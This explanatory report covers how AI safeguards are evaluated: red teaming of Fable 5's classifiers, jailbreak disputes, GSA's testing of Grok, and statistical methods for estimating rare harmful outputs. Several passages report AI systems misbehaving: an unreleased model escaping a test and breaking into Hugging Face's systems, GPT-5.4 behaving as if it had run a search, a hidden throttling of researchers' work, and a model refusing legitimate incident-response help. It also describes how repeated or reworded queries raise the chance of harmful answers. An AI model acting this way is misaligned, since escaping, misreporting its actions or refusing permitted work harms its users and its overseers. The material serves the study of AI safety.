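| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one earlier attack, about five on another method | One difficult task and several simpler ones completed, no universal jailbreak |
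| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Total hours are a poor guide to how hard a system is to break. The AI Security Institute made progress within hours and was still working on its attack when Fable launched. A competition lasting about 1,000 hours produced only two narrow successes, but contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A determined attacker might be able to do both.

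The system card has no matching section on attacks against the new biology classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested resistance to requests about biological weapons, but with a much narrower constitution and an older model.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

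### The restriction that users could not see

Users received a notice when the classifiers detected a request about biology or cybersecurity, but at first they received none when the request concerned developing advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that Fable would "limit effectiveness" on such work without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Accounts differ on what happened to these requests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes degraded answers, while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes a silent switch to a lesser model.

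Anthropic feared that Fable would help other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, but was unsure how serious this risk was. The restriction also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". A hidden restriction can do more damage than a refusal, because a researcher who receives weak code for a training experiment might conclude that the idea is bad and abandon it. After a refusal, the researcher would know to look elsewhere.

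Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, with a fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic also said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and raise fewer false alarms, but it called the decision to hide the restriction "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

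### A wider safety margin

Anthropic uses a safety margin because classifiers miss some harmful requests. The wider the margin, the more clearly safe a request has to look before the classifiers allow it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable's margin for cybersecurity was much wider than in any earlier launch. The company also published its four categories of cybersecurity work and how the classifiers should treat each.

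| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
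| Benign | Debugging, responding to an attack, analysing malware | Allow, though the safety margin may catch some |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. It was responding to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

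Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic did not publish how many more. The Decoder notes that users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

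Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale to make such decisions more consistent. In an early draft, evaluators score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If it adds nothing to existing tools, they stop scoring and label it informational. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have received that label. Under pressure from a government that had shown it could force the product off the market, Anthropic still blocked it, even though doing so made the product worse for ordinary programmers.

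### The August revision

Anthropic narrowed the biology block on 6 August and announced the change the next day. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version allowed more harmless requests and still generally blocked harmful and dual-use ones.

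In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and give health professionals more support with clinical work.

Anthropic continued to block dual-use research, including virology, toxicology and molecule design. It uses the blood-pressure drug captopril to show why harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Scientists developed captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about such work could come from a drug company or a poisoner, and the text alone might not reveal which. As a result, Anthropic still considered Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

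Anthropic had also changed the fallback, so blocked biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with better scientific reasoning. People whose requests were still blocked would therefore get better answers than in June. This helps legitimate researchers, but the block's safety also depends on how Opus 5 handles the requests it receives.

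### What the 85% figure leaves open

A classifier can trigger fewer fallbacks because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because it has become more lenient. Anthropic says its classifier improved, but either change could produce the 85% figure.

Suppose the old classifier diverted 10,000 biology requests, including 99 harmful ones, and missed one other harmful request. If the new classifier diverts 1,500 and catches the same 99, fallbacks fall by 85%. If it catches only 50 of the harmful requests and treats all the others the same way, fallbacks fall by 85.5%. Harmful requests are so rare that a classifier could miss half of them with almost no effect on the number of fallbacks.

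Anthropic did not publish what share of harmful biology requests the classifier caught before or after the revision. It also reported no new red teaming of the classifier, and its use of the word "generally" allows for some misses. The public evidence supports the claim that Fable became much more useful for everyday biology, but the claim that it remained as safe is supported only by Anthropic's own statement.

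A better test would run both classifiers on the same fresh set of harmful and dual-use requests. If the new classifier blocked all 300 harmful requests in a random sample, its miss rate for such requests would be below about 1%, by the bound used for the pharmacy. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so Anthropic would also need to repeat the red teaming. Publishing results by topic might show attackers where to concentrate, but they would learn little from a single overall rate.

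### Complaints from defenders and evaluators

Security staff object that broad blocks slow them down while attackers use other models. Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls this *The safety penalty*. He describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Bianco does not name the model that refused, but cites Fable as an example of a new model with tighter guardrails. He advises security teams to track refusal rates and keep an alternative model ready.

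His complaint covers both mistaken and intended blocks. Anthropic's own rules class incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocking them is a mistake that a better classifier could make less common. But Anthropic intends Fable to block an analyst's request for a working exploit, because the same code would help an attacker and the classifier can't identify who is asking. This reason becomes weaker as freely available models catch up, because the block then slows defenders without denying attackers much.

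*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes a different difficulty for organisations that measure AI models. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to an older model on about 8% of tasks in its general index. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

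The higher score describes what a customer with the fallback receives, and the lower one describes what Fable itself will answer. Neither measures the unrestricted model. Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score from June may not describe the product in August.

Some evaluators could not test Fable at all. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and Fable's answers for 30 days, which it said would help it find and fix jailbreaks. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with secret questions, declined to share those questions on these terms.

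### Access for verified users

Anthropic relaxes some limits for specialists whose identity it has verified, and OpenAI also varies its limits by user. Project Glasswing gives approved organisations access to Mythos without the cybersecurity blocks for defensive security work. Other security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the limits on Opus but not Fable. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

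A vaccine laboratory and a stranger may send exactly the same request, and a classifier that checks only the request can't tell them apart. If the developer knows who the users are, it can decide to trust the laboratory. But an approved user may misuse the model or lose control of an account, so monitoring still matters. Students and small laboratories may also find it harder to prove a legitimate need than a large drug company would.

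### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the biology and cybersecurity blocks when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, restricted the same areas. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists offensive cybersecurity, a large fraction of dual-use biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks as restricted. Blocked requests about biology and AI development go to Opus 5, while those about cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. If a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, Fable blocks the request without passing it to another model.

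Each new model creates work for the people who maintain these guardrails. The cybersecurity system uses a probe that reads one model's internal numbers, so Anthropic can't reuse Fable 5's probe unchanged on Fable 5.2. Even if the rules stay the same, earlier red-teaming results don't establish how well the guardrails work with the new model.

The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the block again. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

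Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and AI development, the areas that Anthropic says had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic initially hid its restriction on AI development to avoid false alarms, so making it visible may have reduced precision less than the company feared. Anthropic does not give the rates, and a biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier is charged for the refusal.

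## The US General Services Administration: whether to admit Grok

Anthropic could narrow its biology block by rewriting the rules and retraining a classifier. An organisation that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but it can refuse the model, limit the tasks staff may use it for, add its own filters and instructions, or stop using it later. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US federal government, makes such decisions for a platform that many agencies share. Its best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA tested Grok in 2025 and agreed a price for it that September, but was still keeping it off the platform five months later.

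### Evaluations before a model joins USAi

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a website where federal employees could try AI models from several companies. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* describes three evaluations that a model goes through before GSA admits it. These are a safety evaluation, which covers whether the model produces hate speech, an evaluation of how well it answers questions, and red teaming.

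Agencies then choose among the admitted models. In FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said that the platform shows which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, but that each agency must decide what risk it will accept. Each agency gets its own copy of the tool, and GSA can't see other agencies' usage data. This keeps their work private, but GSA may never hear about failures their staff find.

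Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained part of the red-teaming method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*. The team tests a model with no system prompt, then an ordinary one, then a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behaviour. Comparing the results can show where a fault comes from. If a model produces hate speech only under the negative prompt, a deployer can reduce the risk by controlling who writes the system prompt. If it does so without a system prompt, every application built on the model needs a safeguard.

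GSA's public code on GitHub included a tool called ViolentUTF-API. The guide to a related project by the same GSA-affiliated developer mentions testing for toxicity and misinformation. FedScoop thought the code matched the red teaming Whitman described, but GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency also used other tools. The code does not show which prompts GSA gave Grok or what score the agency required.

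Whitman's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) covers GSA's own use of AI. An AI Oversight Committee reviews each proposed use, and a board of senior officials sets how much risk the agency will accept. High-impact uses need an impact statement, a plan for testing in realistic conditions and an independent evaluation. These requirements don't apply while GSA is only assessing whether to buy a product. If a high-impact system breaks the rules after launch, the board can order it shut down.

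This committee may be the same group as the safety team that tested Grok. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, another version of the same text, has "AI Safety Team" where Whitman's version has "AI Oversight Committee". However, an official told FedScoop that the safety teams reviewing models for USAi were specific to that platform.

### Approving a family of models

GSA approves models by "family". Whitman said his staff would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then ask a safety board whether the family met its standards. This saves work, since suppliers sell several versions of a model at once and release new ones often.

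Models with the same name can differ in size, training and safeguards, so approving them as a group is risky. Suppose an agency allows a violation rate of up to 5% and puts 500 hostile prompts to each of two models in a family. The flagship breaks a rule five times (1%) and a cheaper, faster version 40 times (8%). Their combined rate is 4.5%, so the family passes even though the faster model fails on its own. If staff then send 80% of their requests to the faster model because it costs less, the expected rate on equally hostile prompts is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 8%, or 6.6%. Testing only the flagship would be worse, because the agency would see only the 1% rate.

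A model's settings can matter as much as its version. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, apparently after xAI added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the instruction. Because such a change can alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing the underlying model, the value of approving a whole model family depends on how well the approval describes the versions and settings it covers.

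### The 2025 tests

xAI seems to have lost an early agreement because of the July posts. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that xAI was due to get a deal like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the plan fell through after the posts. xAI apologised for the posts and blamed an update to its code. In the same month, a GitHub repository that referred to GSA's work with Grok disappeared from public view after FedScoop asked about it.

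USAi launched without Grok. GSA said it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination". xAI did not comment.

Meanwhile the safety team was analysing Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to an official cited in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, the team tried to reproduce the July failures, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. It passed the results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. Whitman, who was also chief AI officer, headed that office. It had lent data scientists for the tests, so the people judging the results were close to those who produced them, as with GOV.UK Chat.

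The official's statement permits use of Grok 4 under guidelines, which falls short of finding it safe. GSA does not appear to have published those guidelines, so outsiders can't tell which tasks or settings they rule out. The official also did not say whether the team had reproduced the July failures. Failure to reproduce them would be weak reassurance, because the instruction that seems to have caused them had already been removed. The negative system prompt is a better test of what Grok might do under another bad instruction.

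### Permission to buy and admission to USAi

On 25 September 2025 GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents under an 18-month offer, valid until March 2027. In its press release, GSA promised help from xAI's engineers but did not mention any test results, and Musk said that xAI's models were now "unlocked for every federal agency". Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported the deal as approval for official use by every agency.

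That description runs together several decisions that different people make.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agreement | GSA and the supplier | Agencies can buy the product at the agreed price |
| Admission to USAi | GSA, after its three evaluations | Staff at participating agencies can try the model on the shared platform |
| FedRAMP authorisation | A federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services | Agencies can rely on a shared security review |
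| Authority to operate | The agency that will use the product | The agency can run the product in its own systems |

When the purchasing agreement for Grok was announced in September 2025, the model was still not available on USAi. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a digest of a Fast Company report, attributes this to continuing safety tests.

The price agreement arguably needs a lower bar than USAi. An agency that buys Grok has chosen it and remains responsible for checking it, whereas admission to USAi would offer it to staff at many agencies that had not chosen it. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* quotes GSA budget documents that list 15 pilot agencies on the platform and a long waiting list. But a small agency with no testers may assume, particularly at a price of 42 cents, that a GSA deal means someone has already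 checked Grok.

The deal also let agencies buy Grok 4 Fast, which xAI promoted as cost-efficient, but the official mentioned only Grok 3 and Grok 4 when describing the tests. GSA may have tested Grok 4 Fast without saying so. If it relied on approval of the Grok family instead, it took the same risk as the hypothetical agency with the cheaper model.

### The internal report

In January 2026 Grok drew international criticism for producing sexualised deepfake images of people without their consent. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. The tests GSA has described seem to concern text, in which case they would not have checked for such images.

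On 27 February, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) revealed that a GSA team had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The report concluded that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns. In the preceding weeks, GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site. The site displayed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

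This may be consistent with the 2025 decision. An "unguarded configuration" probably means the model without a protective system prompt or filters. Grok 4 might behave acceptably within the safety team's guidelines and badly outside them, a difference that Whitman's three test conditions could reveal. The distinction matters for USAi because agencies can also connect their own software to its models. Developers who do this usually write their own system prompts, and some will write poor ones. The later tests may also have been harder, or have found faults that the earlier ones missed.

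Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, and had "followed established procedures". He added that GSA was determined to keep the process on schedule. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

No scores from any of these tests are public. GSA has described its evaluations in general terms, and an official has stated the outcome for Grok 4. The internal report's findings are known only through journalism and unnamed sources. MLCommons publishes the boundaries between its grades, but GSA does not appear to have published a pass mark, a violation rate or a list of the risks it tests. Lawfare complains more broadly that the public can't see the results of the evaluations the government should be running before it uses such systems. Publishing an overall rate would give attackers little help, as with Anthropic's biology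 classifier, and would let agencies outside USAi see what they were buying.

The Defense Department received similar warnings about Grok but went ahead with it. The Wall Street Journal reports that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share, and that the Pentagon's responsible-AI team later circulated memos questioning its safety. But xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. Buyers weigh contract terms as well as test results, so a supplier can make up for weak results with better terms. Public Citizen, which is campaigning to keep Grok out of government, objects in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that the administration approved Grok for classified settings despite the warnings.

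### The agreement with NIST

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement to get help with its testing from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. In its own announcement, GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies.

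Such guidance could address much of what went wrong over Grok, for instance by specifying which models in a family need separate tests and which settings an approval covers. But neither announcement mentions Grok, bias or hate speech. By early December 2026, no guideline, checklist or tool from the agreement appeared to be public.

CAISI's parent department made a separate agreement with xAI in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to let the government test powerful models. Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release, which is a separate question from whether a benefits office should use them.

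Agencies may now rely more on GSA's judgement, because an agency that has paid for GSA's tests has less reason to run its own. USAi began charging agencies in September 2026. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), a GSA official argues that the service is worth paying for because GSA handles acquisition and testing, so teams "can just rapidly turn the key". A year earlier, Shive had stressed that agencies had a duty to vet models themselves.

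### Grok's present status

Few civilian agencies seem to have made serious use of the 42-cent offer. For *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), Reuters examined federal records for 2025 and found more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier. Only three involved Grok or xAI, all limited tests or pilots, while 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. The records are incomplete, and Grok had been on offer for only the last three months of that year. In April 2026 xAI also lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to one person familiar with the matter, Grok had not met the department's requirements. By May the company was seeking FedRAMP's High authorisation, for sensitive work, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. xAI did not respond to Reuters' questions.

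GSA does not appear to have announced Grok's admission to USAi since the February report, but it runs a public site that uses Grok. America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using about 29,000 government websites, opened on 29 September 2026 and runs on Grok and Google's Gemini, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The White House's design studio built it. If it uses a newer version of Grok than those GSA tested in 2025, the old results may not apply.

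When asked about the 2020 election on the site's first day, the chatbot replied that official sources show no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began refusing "political questions". Either model could have written the original answer. Whoever added the restriction had little time to find out how many harmless election questions it would also block.

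## Estimating and finding the failures a test suite missed

A test suite can count only the failures that occur while it runs. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none, yet at a million requests a day the chatbot would give about 100 such answers. Testers would need roughly 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Few organisations can write and grade that many, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from small tests, and some developers keep searching for them after launch.

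### Forecasting from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test treats two refused queries as equally safe, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. The first query is a near miss, and several near misses in a small test suggest that a larger set of queries would produce some harmful answers.

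The researchers measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set and sort the results. In a set of 1,000, the highest value estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. To predict the level that one in 100,000 reaches, they convert each probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

They then assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

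log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

Here the score is the level that one query in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. Under this theory, the extremes of most distributions take one of three shapes, and a straight line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts turn out.

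In an invented example, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query | Basis |
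|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test that put each of the 1,000 queries to the model once would almost certainly find nothing.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, as in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one try. This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer would produce at least one 63% of the time.

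### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemicals or biological agents. On four models, the researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

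| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average miss was 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The share within a factor of ten was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead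 a developer to release an unsafe model.

To save computing time, most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because so few samples can't measure very small probabilities. When the highest probability of the keyword for any query rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

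In another experiment, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest chance of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the small set had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was modest in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it can act than its answers to such questions suggest.

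Forecasts were less useful for planning attacks. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a red team should spend its budget on many queries to a cheaper model or fewer queries to a better one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%.

The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. A service that handles billions of queries would require extrapolating much further from a line still fitted to ten points.

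### When attackers choose the queries

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial to make this roughly true, but acknowledge that attackers may break the assumption by adapting their queries to the model. An attacker changes a query that is refused and can repeat or share one that gets a useful answer. In PRISM Eval's small pilot for AILuminate, prompts that a program had adapted to the target succeeded nearly ten times as often, an increase that a forecast based on the first attempts could not have accounted for.

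Simply repeating a query can make a harmful answer much more likely. In the invented example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a one-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer. A user who sends that query once will probably get a harmless answer. An attacker who finds it and sends it 137 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

For ordinary users, a developer can get closer to the real distribution by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the bad replies. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of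 those observed after launch.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used the web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. An organisation without its own logs can use public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts based on a collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

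Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably be absent from a million replayed ones. People also devised the attacks in those conversations for the old model, so replay may miss attacks they would devise for the new one.

### Making rare failures easier to sample

Several studies from 2026 try to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this aim with that of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts are better suited to predicting when a rare failure will appear as use grows.

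Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a query produces any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They adjust the model's internal numbers to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that. Each harmful answer then receives a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

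If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. This method matched the results of plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Testing each query only once can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries, none of them jailbreaks, to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each query instead, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording can also raise the risk. For one query, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model,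 from about one in a million to 19%.

They also used 30% of the paraphrased queries to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every query in the second group closely resembled one in the first. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method works for new kinds of requests. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

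Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses and searches near them for worse ones. It then estimates the probability of a failure by multiplying the shares that pass each level. If a tenth of prompts pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second and 30% of the remainder reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. An estimate took as few as 200 evaluations. The failures were very long or repetitive answers, and the prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

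*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also samples more heavily where failures are common, then corrects for the resulting bias. It measures error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% on nearly solved benchmarks, with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. That precision applies only to the range of questions the benchmark covers, and an attacker can go outside it.

### Estimating unseen types of failure

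A deployer may also want to know how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a simple answer:

share of further failures that will be of new types = types seen exactly once / failures observed

Suppose the pharmacy's testers have observed 60 failures. Five types account for 56 of them, and four other types have occurred once each. The estimate is 4/60, so about 7% of further failures should be of types the testers have not seen. This is because exactly four of the 60 failures would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 59. If 1% of 20,000 customer messages led to failures, about 13 of those 200 failures would be of unseen types.

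*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing, comparing new program behaviours to new species, and found that the estimate was a useful indicator of the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate can help even before any error appears. If testers sort all behaviours into types and each error would form a type of its own, the chance of an error is at most the chance of an unseen type.

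Sixty failures give only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of failure types. At 95% confidence, it puts the true share within 67 percentage points of the 7% estimate, a margin too wide to be useful. Narrowing that margin to five points would take more than 10,000 failures. The typical error is smaller. For 60 failures, the worst-case figure in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies a typical error of up to about ten points.

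The estimate can also mislead for reasons that a larger sample wouldn't cure:

- **Copies of one attack.** If testers reword every successful prompt 20 times, hardly any type will appear only once, and the estimate will fall towards zero without any gain in safety.
- **Testers who change course.** A tester who abandons each type after finding it produces too many types seen once, while one who keeps exploiting a weakness produces too few. *STADS* found that this bias was large early in a test and faded later.
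- **The choice of types.** Sixty failures sorted into 2,000 narrow types will look mostly new, but the same failures sorted into five broad types will not.
- **Repairs.** If the pharmacy fixes all nine known types, every failure that remains will be of a new type.

The estimate also doesn't account for severity, and one of the unseen types of failure could be an answer that gives a fatal dose. It leaves out any type that the grader doesn't recognise as a failure.

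### Measures of test coverage

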